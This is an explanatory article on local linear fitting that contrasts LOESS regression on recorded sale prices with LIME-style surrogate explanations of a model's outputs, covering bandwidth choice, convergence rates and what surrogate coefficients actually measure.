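# Local models fitted to a black box's outputs and local regression on observed data: when each is reliable

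## Two ways to fit a simple model near one point

Local linear fitting describes a complicated relationship near one point with a straight line, or with a plane when there are several inputs. Statisticians apply it to recorded data and call it local regression, locally weighted regression or LOESS. Since 2016, people who build and audit machine-learning models have also applied it to the outputs of trained models to explain single predictions, most often with a method called LIME. Both uses produce a short list of coefficients, which readers tend to take as an account of how the outcome depends on the inputs. The two lists can differ a good deal because one is fitted to recorded outcomes and the other to a model's outputs.

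*Estimation, Interpretation, and Hypothesis Testing for Nonparametric Hedonic House Price Functions* (McMillen and Redfearn, 2007) uses the example of a three-bedroom house of 2,000 square feet, about 186 square metres, in Elmhurst near Chicago. Suppose the owner asks a valuation firm, which has trained a model on past sales, how much an extra square metre would add to the house's value. An analyst can enter slightly different floor areas into the model and see how the predicted price changes, or set the model aside and look up what buyers paid for slightly smaller and larger houses nearby.

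Let x stand for the inputs of a case (floor area, lot size, location), y for its outcome (the sale price) and x₀ for the inputs of the house in question. The true regression function, m(x), is the average outcome among cases with inputs x. We can't observe m directly because each sale price is m(x) plus noise from factors the inputs leave out, such as a seller's impatience. The black box, f̂(x), is a trained model that an analyst can query but that is too complex to interpret directly. It estimates m, but may do so poorly near x₀.

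The neighbourhood of x₀ is the set of cases close enough to x₀ to affect the fit. A weight function gives each case a weight that falls with its distance from x₀, and the neighbourhood width h (also called the bandwidth or kernel width) sets how quickly the weight falls. The local slope is one input's coefficient in a linear fit that uses these weights. For floor area, the slope is measured in dollars per square metre, with the other inputs held fixed.

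There is an economic reason to expect the slope to vary across the market. Wallace (1996), in *Hedonic-Based Price Indexes for Housing*, points out that buyers cannot combine one house's bathrooms with another's location. Because characteristics come in bundles, the price surface is probably curved, so the implicit price of a square metre depends on the house's characteristics.

### Local regression on recorded outcomes

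Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, set out the procedure that became LOESS. Fitting polynomials to short stretches of a time series was already decades old. Cleveland extended it to points with uneven spacing. For one input, the steps at x₀ are:

1. Choose what fraction of the n cases should count, and turn it into a number of cases, r.
2. Set h to the distance from x₀ to its r-th nearest case.
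3. Give case i the weight W((xᵢ − x₀)/h). Cleveland's choice for W is the "tricube" function, W(u) = (1 − |u|³)³ when |u| is below 1, and zero otherwise.
4. Fit a straight line to the outcomes by weighted least squares. Its height at x₀ estimates m(x₀), and its slope is the local slope.

To guard against outliers, one can also compute the residuals, reduce the weights of cases with large ones, and refit. Cleveland found two such rounds enough for almost any dataset. A straight line served better than a local average because people mostly plot variables they expect to be related. The fraction in the first step needs more thought. For exploratory plots, Cleveland suggests values between 0.2 and 0.8, starting from 0.5 when there is no better idea. When the curve itself is the final result, Cleveland suggests a leave-one-out check. The next section covers this choice and what happens when few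 cases lie near x₀.

One of Cleveland's examples shows how the slope can change along a fitted curve. The curve, fitted to data from 158 workers in lead-smelting plants, relates blood lead level to the level of an enzyme that is easier to measure. It is roughly quadratic up to an enzyme level of 400 micrograms per decilitre and flat above that. A single line through all 158 workers would therefore give the wrong local slope for a worker above 400.

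Cleveland mainly wanted the height of the curve, but economists who study housing wanted its slopes. Cleveland and Devlin (1988) extended the method to several inputs, and Meese and Wallace (1991), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Dynamic Hedonic Price Models*, soon used it to estimate implicit prices of housing attributes in two Californian counties. McMillen and Redfearn interpret the coefficients at a target house directly as the marginal effects there. In the Elmhurst regression, a sale gets more weight if the house is nearby and more if it is similar in size and bedrooms. McMillen and Redfearn's own application estimates how house prices vary with distance from Chicago's elevated railway. Buyers pay more to live near a station in richer areas on the north and southwest sides, but prices rise with distance from the line in poorer areas on the west and south sides. A conventional regression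 gives one average coefficient, which doesn't show this change of sign.

### LIME on a model's outputs

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to help people decide whether to trust a classifier's prediction, whatever kind of classifier it is. It fits a local surrogate: a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the black box near x₀. The steps are:

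1. Generate a large number of inputs z by perturbing or sampling. For text, LIME deletes random words; for images, it greys out patches.
2. Query the black box at each z and record f̂(z).
3. Give z the weight exp(−D(x₀, z)²/h²), where D is a distance.
4. Select at most K inputs with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit those K by weighted least squares.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises the weighted mismatch between g and the black box f̂ plus a penalty on the complexity of g. For text and images, g takes as input zeros and ones that mark whether each word or image patch is present, whatever input the black box uses.

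For data in tables, such as house sales, the software's first step is to draw each column separately from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*. The draws therefore cluster around the average of the training data rather than around x₀, and only the weights make the fit local. The default width in the Python version is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar can find no justification for this figure. A later section works out what the coefficients converge to under such choices.

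The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood. Calculating it does not require sale prices. Predictive accuracy is how closely the black box itself, f̂, matches real outcomes on cases outside its training data.

### The same least-squares problem

Leaving aside LIME's limit on the number of inputs and Cleveland's outlier step, both recipes find the intercept a and slopes b that minimise

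Σᵢ wᵢ [rᵢ − a − b·(uᵢ − x₀)]²

where uᵢ is an input, wᵢ its weight and rᵢ a response. Local regression puts real houses in for uᵢ and their sale prices in for rᵢ. LIME puts in generated houses and the model's outputs. The solution has the same closed form in both cases, (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWr, where Z holds a column of ones and the centred inputs, W holds the weights on its diagonal and r is the column of responses.

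An invented example shows how much can depend on that last column. Five houses near the one in Elmhurst have sold. They differ only in floor area, and h is 30 square metres.

| Floor area (m²) | Tricube weight | Sale price ($1,000) | Model output ($1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 0.35 | 352 | 366 |
| 176 | 0.89 | 371 | 377 |
| 186 | 1.00 | 398 | 392 |
| 196 | 0.89 | 415 | 405 |
| 206 | 0.35 | 452 | 421 |

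The weighted fit to the sale prices gives a local slope of about $2,380 per square metre, and the same fit to the model's outputs gives about $1,380. Because the fitted slope is linear in the responses, the $1,000 difference equals the slope from regressing the model's errors, y − f̂, on floor area with the same weights. This model overprices the small houses and underprices the large ones. Five sales are too few to show whether that is a fault in the model, since the buyer of the largest house may have overpaid.

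Noise is the main practical difference between the two columns. The sale prices are noisy, and the analyst has only as many sales as the market has produced. The outputs of an ordinary trained model have no noise, in the sense that the same input always returns the same output, and the analyst can generate thousands more. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 queries to a forest of 1,000 trees took a laptop under three seconds. More queries make the surrogate describe f̂ more exactly, but they add no information about m.

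### Observed and generated inputs

The inputs can be chosen separately from the responses. The first step of the generic recipe in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) is to "sample, or generate" the neighbourhood, and several methods fit a surrogate to the black box's outputs at real cases.

Zafar and Khan (2019) designed *DLIME* because LIME's random draws gave different explanations on different runs. DLIME sorts the training cases into clusters, finds the case nearest to x₀, and fits a linear model to that case's whole cluster. Over ten runs on one test case, the feature sets LIME selected differed by 9% to 58% on average, depending on the dataset and model, while DLIME's did not differ. This consistency does not show that DLIME's coefficients are good, because any procedure without a random step gives the same result each time. With only two clusters per dataset, the "neighbourhood"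 can also include a large share of all patients.

Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, give a better reason. Their method, SLISE, forces a linear model through the black box's output at x₀ and looks for the largest set of real cases whose outputs that linear model matches within a chosen tolerance, regardless of their distance from x₀. They describe data that lie on two separate lines with a gap between them. Two classifiers can do equally well on such data and still behave differently in the gap, where they had no training data. A surrogate that samples from the gap picks up that arbitrary behaviour. Björklund and colleagues concede that such a surrogate is accurate about the model, but they doubt its relevance to a user who will never meet a case from the gap.

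*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, a method that clearly shows the link between local explanations and local regression. MAPLE weights each training case by how often a random forest puts it in the same leaf as x₀, then solves the weighted regression above. It can be fitted to the recorded outcomes, as a predictive model in its own right, or to another model's predictions at the same inputs, to explain that model.

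| | Response: observed outcomes | Response: model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed inputs** | Local regression: Cleveland's LOESS; MAPLE as a predictor | Surrogate on real cases: DLIME, SLISE, MAPLE as an explainer |
| **Generated inputs** | Empty | Surrogate on made-up cases: LIME |

One cell is empty because generated houses have no sale prices. If software draws floor area and bedrooms independently, some draws will be one-bedroom houses of 400 square metres. The model returns a price for them, as it does for any row of numbers, but there is no recorded sale to compare it with. If someone built and sold such a house, it would become an observed input. Using the model's own predictions as the missing prices would give the fit in the cell on the right.

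The two surrogate cells also differ from each other. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the way an analyst generates the neighbourhood determines what the explanation means, because it sets the region where the surrogate has to imitate the black box. Using real cases keeps that region where the data are, but the surrogate is still fitted to the black box's outputs rather than to observed outcomes. In the five-house example, all the inputs were real and the slopes still differed by $1,000.

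### The model question and the data question

We can ask two questions about the Elmhurst house. The model question is how f̂ responds to its inputs here. An owner who wants to contest the firm's valuation needs that answer, especially if the model is wrong. The data question is how the outcome depends on the inputs here, which is a question about m. A buyer comparing two houses needs that answer. Freiesleben, Molnar and König (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that research on interpretable models often conflates these two goals, which they call model audit and scientific inference. They think a suitably designed summary of a model can still reveal properties of the data's distribution, provided that its designer says which property it is meant to estimate and how uncertain the estimate is.

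*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two sources of error. Predictive accuracy suffers when the model approximates the relationships in the data poorly. Descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation method captures what the model has learned, suffers later, when someone analyses the model. Fidelity measures a surrogate's descriptive accuracy. Using a surrogate to answer a question about the model depends only on descriptive accuracy, but using it to answer a question about the data depends on both. Local regression is fitted directly to the data, so it is subject only to its own error. The paper adds that average accuracy is not enough, because a model can do well overall and badly on one group of cases. For a local slope, the cases that matter are those near x₀.

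Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME correctly showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which come from the message headers. This was a valuable finding about the model, but the same association was in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. A regression on the recorded labels would therefore have found it too. Using outcome data protects an analyst from a model's mistakes, but not from oddities in how the data were collected.

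*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) defines the distinction mathematically. A statistic of a dataset takes a table of cases and returns a few numbers, such as the mean or the local slope of sale prices. A statistic of a function takes a function, a probability distribution and a point, and also returns a few numbers; the paper lists LIME as an example. Because the distribution is part of the definition, changing how one generates the inputs changes the statistic, even when f̂ and x₀ stay the same.

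Their main argument is that such a statistic needs an interpretation, meaning a clear link to some intuitive concept. They argue that most methods for ranking inputs by importance lack one, because the methods are all meant to show which inputs matter for a prediction but give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea. This is a fair objection to reading LIME's coefficients as "importance". It has less force against a local slope whose inputs, weights and width are stated, since that slope is at least a definite property of f̂. Bordt and colleagues recommend that researchers stop asking whether something counts as an explanation and name the specific question it answers.

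Neither question is about causes. The local slope of m compares houses that differ in size. It does not give the value that a builder would add by extending this house, because larger houses may also be better built in ways that the records omit. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in a model's accuracy or a surrogate's fidelity closes this gap between comparison and causal effect. Accuracy compares the model with outcomes and fidelity compares the explanation with the model, so neither tests the mechanism that produced the outcomes. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or an intervention. Their argument applies equally to a local regression that someone reads causally, but it does not settle which fit comes closer to the slope of m.

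## Theory of local regression: sparse data and the choice of width

A local regression on recorded outcomes can misestimate the slope of m because the outcomes near x₀ contain noise and because m curves within the neighbourhood while the fitted line or plane does not. A wider neighbourhood includes more cases, which averages out more of the noise, but m can curve more within it. The best width depends mainly on the number of cases, n, and the number of inputs, d.

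### Bias and variance at one point

Suppose each outcome is yᵢ = m(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise terms εᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The fitted height at x₀ is a weighted sum of the outcomes, Σᵢ ℓᵢyᵢ. In a local linear fit the ℓᵢ add up to one, and Σᵢ ℓᵢ(xᵢ − x₀) is exactly zero. With one input, m near x₀ is roughly

m(xᵢ) ≈ m(x₀) + m′(x₀)(xᵢ − x₀) + ½ m″(x₀)(xᵢ − x₀)²

Applying the weights ℓᵢ to each term keeps m(x₀) and cancels the slope term. The remaining term, ½ m″(x₀) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)², is the bias. Every case with nonzero weight lies within h of x₀, so the bias is of order h². In a local average, the slope term doesn't cancel, which causes an error wherever the cases lie mostly to one side of x₀.

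The noise contributes a variance of σ² Σᵢ ℓᵢ², which behaves like σ² divided by the number of cases in the neighbourhood. That number is proportional to n h^d, because a neighbourhood of width h in each of d inputs has a volume proportional to h^d. Ruppert and Wand (1994), in *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression*, derived the leading terms of both errors for several inputs. Cheng and Peng, in *Simple and Efficient Improvements of Multivariate Local Linear Regression*, restate them. With the same width for every input, they are:

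bias ≈ ½ h² μ₂ × (the sum of the d second derivatives of m at x₀)

variance ≈ σ² R^d / (n h^d ρ(x₀))

Here μ₂ and R are constants that depend on the shape of the weight function, and ρ(x₀) is the density of cases at x₀.

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it has the form A h⁴ + B σ²/(n h^d). Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives h^(d+4) = dBσ²/(4An). The best width is therefore of order n^(−1/(d+4)), and the mean squared error at that width is of order n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the root mean squared error requires about 5.7 times as many cases with one input, 8 times as many with two and 128 times as many with ten.

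Slopes are harder to estimate than heights, because a slope is a difference in height divided by a distance of order h. Dividing by h turns a variance of order σ²/(n h^d) into one of order σ²/(n h^(d+2)). Masry and Mielniczuk (1999), in *Local linear regression estimation for time series with long-range dependence*, give this rate for independent errors. They add that the estimated slopes converge on the true ones only if n h^(d+2) grows without limit. For heights, it is enough that n h^d grows without limit.

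These results assume that m has continuous second derivatives near x₀, that the density of cases there is positive and smooth, and that the whole neighbourhood lies inside the range of the data. If m has a kink at x₀, as Cleveland's blood-lead curve may have at 400 micrograms, there is no single slope to estimate. If m has a third derivative and the weights are symmetric, the bias of the slope is also of order h². The best width for estimating the slope is then of order n^(−1/(d+6)), and the mean squared error of the slope estimate is of order n^(−4/(d+6)).

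No method can improve these exponents without assuming more about m. Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that, for functions with p derivatives, the typical error in estimating the k-th derivative can shrink no faster than n^(−(p−k)/(2p+d)). Taking p = 2 and k = 0 gives the local linear rate for heights, and p = 3 and k = 1 gives the rate for slopes. The constants cannot be improved much either. Fan (1993) showed in *Local Linear Regression Smoothers and Their Minimax Efficiencies* that with one input the local linear fit is nearly as efficient as any estimator can be in the worst case. Fan, Gasser and colleagues proved in *Local Polynomial Regression* that with several inputs it is still the best of the linear smoothers, the methods whose estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes.

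### How quickly a neighbourhood empties

If 10,000 cases are spread evenly through a d-dimensional unit cube, with each input running from 0 to 1, a box of edge 0.2 around an interior point should contain 10,000 × 0.2^d of them.

| Inputs | Expected cases in a box of edge 0.2 | Coefficients to estimate | Edge of a box that holds 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 | 0.63 |
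| 10 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.79 |

With five inputs, the box usually contains too few cases for least squares to have a unique solution. With ten inputs, the box would be empty in about 999 out of 1,000 such datasets, and a dataset would need about a billion cases for the box to contain ten per coefficient.

The alternative is to widen the box, but in ten dimensions a box that captures a tenth of the cases covers 79% of the range of every input. If floor areas were spread evenly from 80 to 280 square metres, the "neighbours" of the 186-square-metre house in Elmhurst would range from 107 to 265 square metres, and a plane fitted to them would hardly be local. A box that captures only 110 cases, ten per coefficient, must still cover 64% of the range of every input.

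With more inputs, more cases also lie near a boundary. The box of edge 0.2 fits inside the cube only if x₀ is at least 0.1 away from every face, which holds for 64% of cases with two inputs, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Near a boundary the neighbourhood is lopsided. A local linear fit still estimates the height better than a local average does, but its slope becomes less accurate. Suppose the sales near the Elmhurst house centre on 206 square metres instead of 186, and the true price of an extra square metre falls by $10 with each square metre of size. The fitted slope is then about $200 too low, however many sales there are.

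Cheng and Peng call the slower convergence with more inputs the curse of dimensionality, and note that inverting a matrix built from only a few weighted cases makes the estimate unstable. To remedy this for heights, they combine the local fits at 3^d points around x₀. This leaves the leading bias unchanged and cuts the variance by a constant factor. The reduction grows rapidly with d, but the exponent of n in the convergence rate stays the same.

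### Choosing the width with held-out outcomes

The formula for the best width contains the noise variance, the curvature of m and the density of cases at x₀, none of which the analyst knows. Choosing the h with the smallest residuals doesn't work. As the course notes *3.4 Bandwidth selection* explain, this always drives h towards zero, where the curve runs through the recorded outcomes and reproduces their noise. Leave-one-out cross-validation, the check that Cleveland suggested, avoids the problem:

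1. Pick a candidate width h.
2. Remove case i, fit the local regression at xᵢ to the remaining cases, and record the predicted outcome. Do this for every case.
3. Average the squared differences between the predictions and the outcomes.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the width with the smallest average.

This works because the noise in the removed outcome is independent of the prediction, so the expected squared difference is σ² plus the mean squared error of the fitted height. Since σ² is the same for every h, the procedure ranks widths by how well they recover m, even though nobody observes m. With several inputs, the analyst can search over a separate width for each. An input whose effect is nearly linear then tends to get a large width, because widening adds little bias.

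The main alternative is the plug-in method, which estimates the noise and the curvature and then puts them into the formula. By the late 1990s many studies had reported that plug-in widths were better. Loader (1999) re-examined that evidence in *Bandwidth Selection* and disputed the conclusion, partly because plug-in methods depend heavily on choices the analyst makes beforehand.

Cross-validation usually picks one width for the whole dataset, which may not suit x₀. Under the formula, the neighbourhood should be wider where the noise is greater, the cases are sparser, or m is straighter. Cleveland's rule of using the r nearest cases adapts the width to the density of the cases but not to the curvature of m.

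A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants slopes is that cross-validation chooses the width by the error in the fitted heights. The best width for heights is of order n^(−1/(d+4)), while the best width for slopes is of order n^(−1/(d+6)), which shrinks more slowly as n grows. With two inputs and 10,000 cases, these powers of n differ by a factor of about 1.5, although the ratio of the actual widths also depends on unknown constants. At the best width for heights, again with two inputs, the squared bias of the slope falls like n^(−2/3) but its variance falls only like n^(−1/3). The fitted price curve can therefore be good even when its slopes are mostly noise.

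Cross-validating the slopes directly would need held-out slopes, and no dataset records them. The difference between two neighbouring outcomes divided by the distance between them could stand in for the slope, but it is very noisy. For n equally spaced cases on a unit interval, its variance is 2σ²n², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. With 100 cases, its standard deviation is therefore 141 times σ. *Derivative Estimation with Local Polynomial Fitting* concludes that such variability spoils this kind of cross-validation. Henderson, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient-based smoothing parameter selection for nonparametric regression estimation*, developed a different procedure, whose widths behave in large samples like those chosen with knowledge of the true gradient.

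### The standard error of a local slope

The local slope is also a weighted sum of outcomes, Σᵢ kᵢyᵢ. The kᵢ come from the row of (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW that belongs to the input in question. If the noise is independent, with variance σᵢ² for case i, the standard error of the slope is

SE = √(Σᵢ kᵢ²σᵢ²)

which simplifies to σ√(Σᵢ kᵢ²) when every case has the same noise variance. Standard software for weighted regression often computes something else, because it assumes that a case with a low weight has a noisy outcome. In local regression a low weight only means that the case is far from x₀.

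For the five Elmhurst sales, √(Σᵢ kᵢ²) is about 0.035 per square metre. Suppose σ, the typical difference between a sale price and m for houses like these, is about $15,000. The standard error is then about $520, and a 95% interval around the slope of $2,380 runs from roughly $1,350 to $3,400, which just includes the slope of $1,380 from the model's outputs. The residuals in this fit suggest a smaller σ, but five sales and two coefficients leave only three degrees of freedom, so it would be better to estimate σ from a wider set of sales.

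This standard error measures how much the slope would vary if the same houses sold again with fresh noise, but it does not include bias. The estimate varies around its expected value, which is the slope of a smoothed version of m. The course notes *3.3 Asymptotic properties*, which draw on the textbook by Fan and Gijbels (1996), show this for fitted heights with two limit results. The fitted height minus its expected value is approximately normal around zero, while the fitted height minus m has the same distribution only after subtracting a bias term proportional to h².

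More data doesn't remove this problem if the analyst keeps using the best width. At that width the squared bias of the height is d/4 times its variance, whatever n is. With four inputs, the bias therefore equals one standard error, and a nominal 95% interval covers m only about 83% of the time. With ten inputs, coverage is about 65%. For slopes at their own best width the ratio is (d + 2)/4, so coverage is already about 83% with two inputs.

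One remedy is to choose a narrower neighbourhood than the best one. Masry and Mielniczuk require n h^(d+4) to shrink to zero, which makes the bias negligible next to the noise but widens the interval. Another is to estimate the bias and correct for it. Lu (1996) worked out the bias and covariance of local slopes with several inputs, and Lu's *Multivariate local polynomial fitting for martingale nonlinear regression models* describes bias-adjusted confidence intervals for them. A local quadratic also reduces the effect of curvature, but with ten inputs it has 66 coefficients, compared with 11 for the plane.

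The formula also fails if the noise is correlated between cases. Masry and Mielniczuk study time series whose errors stay correlated over long periods. For these series, adding cases in wide neighbourhoods reduces the variance much more slowly than the formula implies. This affects slopes less than heights, because an error shared by all the neighbours moves the fitted plane up or down without tilting it.

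### What makes the problem easier

Stone's limit applies when the analyst assumes only that m is smooth. Real data often have more structure, and different kinds help in different ways.

If only two of ten inputs affect the outcome and the analyst knows which, the box can be narrow in those two and span the full range of the other eight. It then holds 400 of the 10,000 cases again. Usually, though, the analyst has to find out from the same data which inputs matter, and dropping one that does matter brings the bias back. A less drastic option is to let only some inputs define the neighbourhood and give the rest ordinary linear effects within it. Geographically weighted regression does this, using location to define the neighbourhood.

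The inputs may also be correlated. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, more bathrooms and bigger lots, so ten columns of house data may lie close to a surface of two or three dimensions. As h shrinks, the number of cases within a distance h then falls like h² or h³ instead of h¹⁰, and predictions along the surface become much easier. Estimating separate slopes does not, because finding the effect of floor area on price with bedrooms held fixed requires houses that differ in floor area but have the same number of bedrooms, and there are few of them. The standard errors of the separate coefficients will be large even when the fitted value is accurate.

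If m is additive, a sum of one curve per input, the analyst can estimate each curve with all 10,000 cases, at close to the rate for a single input. But under this assumption the slope for one input can't depend on any other input. That would rule out what McMillen and Redfearn found in Chicago, where the effect of distance from the railway changed sign between areas.

The data can also determine the shape of the neighbourhood. In *Local Linear Forests*, Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018) do this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases into small groups called leaves. As in MAPLE, a case's weight depends on how often it shares a leaf with x₀. The method adds a ridge penalty to the weighted regression to shrink the slopes towards zero and keep them stable. When growing the trees, it fits a ridge regression before each split and then splits on the residuals,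 so that the trees don't use splits on linear trends that the final regression will pick up.

They tested the method on a standard simulated function in which five inputs matter, two through an interaction, one through a quadratic and two linearly. With 1,000 cases and moderate noise, going from 10 inputs to 50 raised the typical error of an ordinary forest from 2.33 to 3.00. The error of the local linear forest rose only from 2.03 to 2.12, because the trees rarely split on the extra inputs, which therefore have almost no influence on the neighbourhood. With 5,000 cases and 10 or 30 inputs, a simpler combination of a lasso and a forest fitted to its residuals did slightly better.

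Forest weights are not worth using when there are few inputs. On a smooth function of three inputs with 600 cases, plain local linear regression had a typical error of 0.22 at the lowest noise level, against 0.69 for the local linear forest, and its error was also lower at the two higher noise levels. Friedberg and colleagues could not run the same comparison in higher dimensions because the standard R function for LOESS accepts at most four inputs, and the locfit package failed on their main simulation with more than six.

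All these results concern heights. Friedberg and colleagues write that they had not yet explored using the method to estimate slopes. Slope estimates need caution because the ridge penalty biases them towards zero by design. A penalty that improves the predicted price may therefore make the estimated value of an extra square metre too low.

### What the rates leave open for one dataset

A rate describes how quickly the error falls as n grows. The size of the error at the analyst's n also depends on the constants A and B, which contain the unknown curvature, noise and density near x₀. If m is nearly a plane, a neighbourhood that covers 79% of every input's range may add little bias, and a regression with ten inputs can estimate the slopes well. But even 400 neighbours in two dimensions may not be enough if m bends sharply.

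The theory also assumes that h shrinks towards zero, but in practice it hardly shrinks when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, the best width is proportional to n^(−1/14), so going from 10,000 cases to a million narrows it by only 28%. In Friedberg and colleagues' simulations on the function with five relevant inputs, nominal 95% intervals for the height contained the true value between 59% and 75% of the time, even though some datasets had 10,000 cases. They think the likely reason is that the large-sample results behind the intervals did not yet apply.

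An analyst can get more useful evidence from the dataset itself by counting the cases that carry substantial weight, checking whether they surround x₀ or lie to one side, and refitting the slope at several widths. If the slope for floor area changes from $2,400 to $1,200 when h goes from 30 to 45 square metres, curvature or noise is affecting it, and the analyst can't tell which from the standard error at a single width. A slope that changes little across widths is more credible, but only if some of the widths were narrow. With ten inputs and 10,000 cases, every width that includes enough cases may be too wide to detect curvature.

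## Theory of local surrogates: what the coefficients measure

A local surrogate can avoid the noise and sparse data that limit local regression. As the number of queries grows, its coefficients converge to fixed values. Those values depend on f̂, but also on where the software places its queries, how it weights them and whether it first sorts the inputs into bins.

### Coefficients for bins

For tabular data, LIME by default divides each input into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. A query gets a one for floor area if its floor area falls into the same bin as that of x₀, and a zero if it doesn't. LIME regresses the outputs on these ones and zeros, so the coefficients are not slopes.

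Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the limit of a slightly simplified version when the black box is itself linear, f̂(x) = a·x + b. They draw queries from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every input. They write the weight as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), as LIME's software does, so ν corresponds to h/√2 in the formula given earlier, and the software's default of 0.75√d is a value of ν. The coefficient of input j approaches

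βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

where αⱼ is the share of the total weight inside x₀'s bin, and θⱼ depends on the bin's edges, the width and the position of x₀. The factor −θⱼ/(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)) turns out to be the weighted mean of input j inside the bin minus its weighted mean outside. The coefficient is therefore proportional to aⱼ, the partial derivative of f̂, and is zero for any input that f̂ ignores.

But the factor differs between inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg took f̂(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further inputs that have no effect. At ν = 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although f̂ responds equally strongly to x₁ and x₂. At ν = 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared while the first did not. A coefficient disappears when the weighted queries centre on the midpoint of the bin, because their means inside and outside the bin are then equal. Such a width exists whenever the midpoint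 lies between x₀ and the mean of the data.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, extended the analysis to the default software and to any bounded f̂. By default, the software picks each query's bins with equal probability, and the weight π depends only on how many of them differ from x₀'s. With p bins per input, let zⱼ be the one or zero for input j, and let c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)exp(−1/(2ν²)). Without a penalty on the coefficients, the limit is

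βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ { p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π zⱼ f̂(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f̂(x)] }

where E averages over the queries. The average weight is cᵈ, and x₀'s bin for input j holds a share 1/(pc) of the total. Substituting these simplifies the formula to

βⱼ = weighted average output inside x₀'s bin for input j − weighted average output outside it

So the coefficient for floor area is in dollars and compares one range of floor areas with all the others. Suppose f̂ adds $1,400 for every square metre, and the queries in the four bins average 110, 150, 180 and 240 square metres. A house in the third bin gets a coefficient of 1,400 × (180 − 166.7), or about $18,700, where 166.7 is the average of the other three bins. A house in the second bin gets about −$37,300, even though f̂ rises with floor area everywhere. If the top bin averaged 280 square metres, the coefficient in the third bin would be zero. Garreau and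 von Luxburg produced this cancellation with a linear model of ten inputs and evenly spread training data. When they went from four bins to five, every coefficient moved close to zero for a case near the middle of the data.

Two houses in the same bins also get the same coefficients, apart from random error, even if f̂ behaves differently at each. A house just across a bin's edge can get very different coefficients. The width has no effect when f̂ is linear, and the same algebra shows this for any f̂ that is a sum of one curve per input. It matters when inputs interact; for a kernel regression model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew.

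### Slopes without bins

With the bins switched off, LIME regresses the outputs on the inputs themselves, as local regression does. Multiplying a normal sampling distribution by a normal-shaped weight gives another normal distribution, whose mean and variance appear in *Explaining the Explainer*:

μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²x₀)/(ν² + σ²)  and  σ̃² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²)

When inputs are normally distributed, the least-squares slope equals the function's average gradient over their distribution (Stein's identity). For a smooth f̂, the surrogate's slopes therefore converge to the average gradient of f̂ in a neighbourhood centred on μ̃, a point between x₀ and the mean of the training data.

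With ten standardised inputs, the default ν is about 2.37, which puts μ̃ 85% of the way from x₀ to the mean. Suppose f̂'s predicted price rises by $1,400 per extra square metre at the 186-square-metre house in Elmhurst, and that this slope falls by $10 for each additional square metre of size. If the training houses average 146 square metres with a standard deviation of 40, LIME's slope converges to about $1,740. At ν = 0.5, μ̃ is only 20% of the way to the mean, and the slope converges to $1,480. Queries spread evenly around x₀ would give $1,400 at any width, because f̂'s gradient changes at a constant rate here.

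### Random error and dependence on settings

The gap between the fitted coefficients and their limit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of queries, so four times as many queries halve it. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times with 1,000 queries on a linear model of Boston house prices, the coefficients clustered around the values predicted by the theory. With too few queries, an input can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next, as Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) note in *Green LIME*. Zafar and Khan designed DLIME because LIME's explanations differed between runs. Those differences are random error of the same kind, so more queries would also have reduced them.

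More queries don't reduce the effect of the settings. In the Elmhurst example, a million queries at the default width would only estimate the same $1,740 more precisely. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 inputs and reported that slight changes in width could change the coefficients a great deal. Some of that change may be random error, which an analyst can check by repeating the fit with new random queries at the same width. If the coefficients barely move between repeats but move a lot when the width changes, the width is the cause.

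### Queries and dimension

Sparse data need not limit a surrogate, because the analyst can query f̂ at any point. If f̂ is smooth, moving the queries closer to x₀ reduces the error that curvature causes in the surrogate's slopes, without adding error from noise, because f̂'s outputs have none. In the limit, d + 1 queries are enough: one at x₀ and one a small step away along each input. At ten queries per coefficient, a ten-input model needs 110 queries inside the box of edge 0.2, whereas local regression would need about a billion cases spread through the cube to get that many in the box. The analyst can also vary floor area while holding bedrooms fixed, although some of those queries may not resemble any real house.

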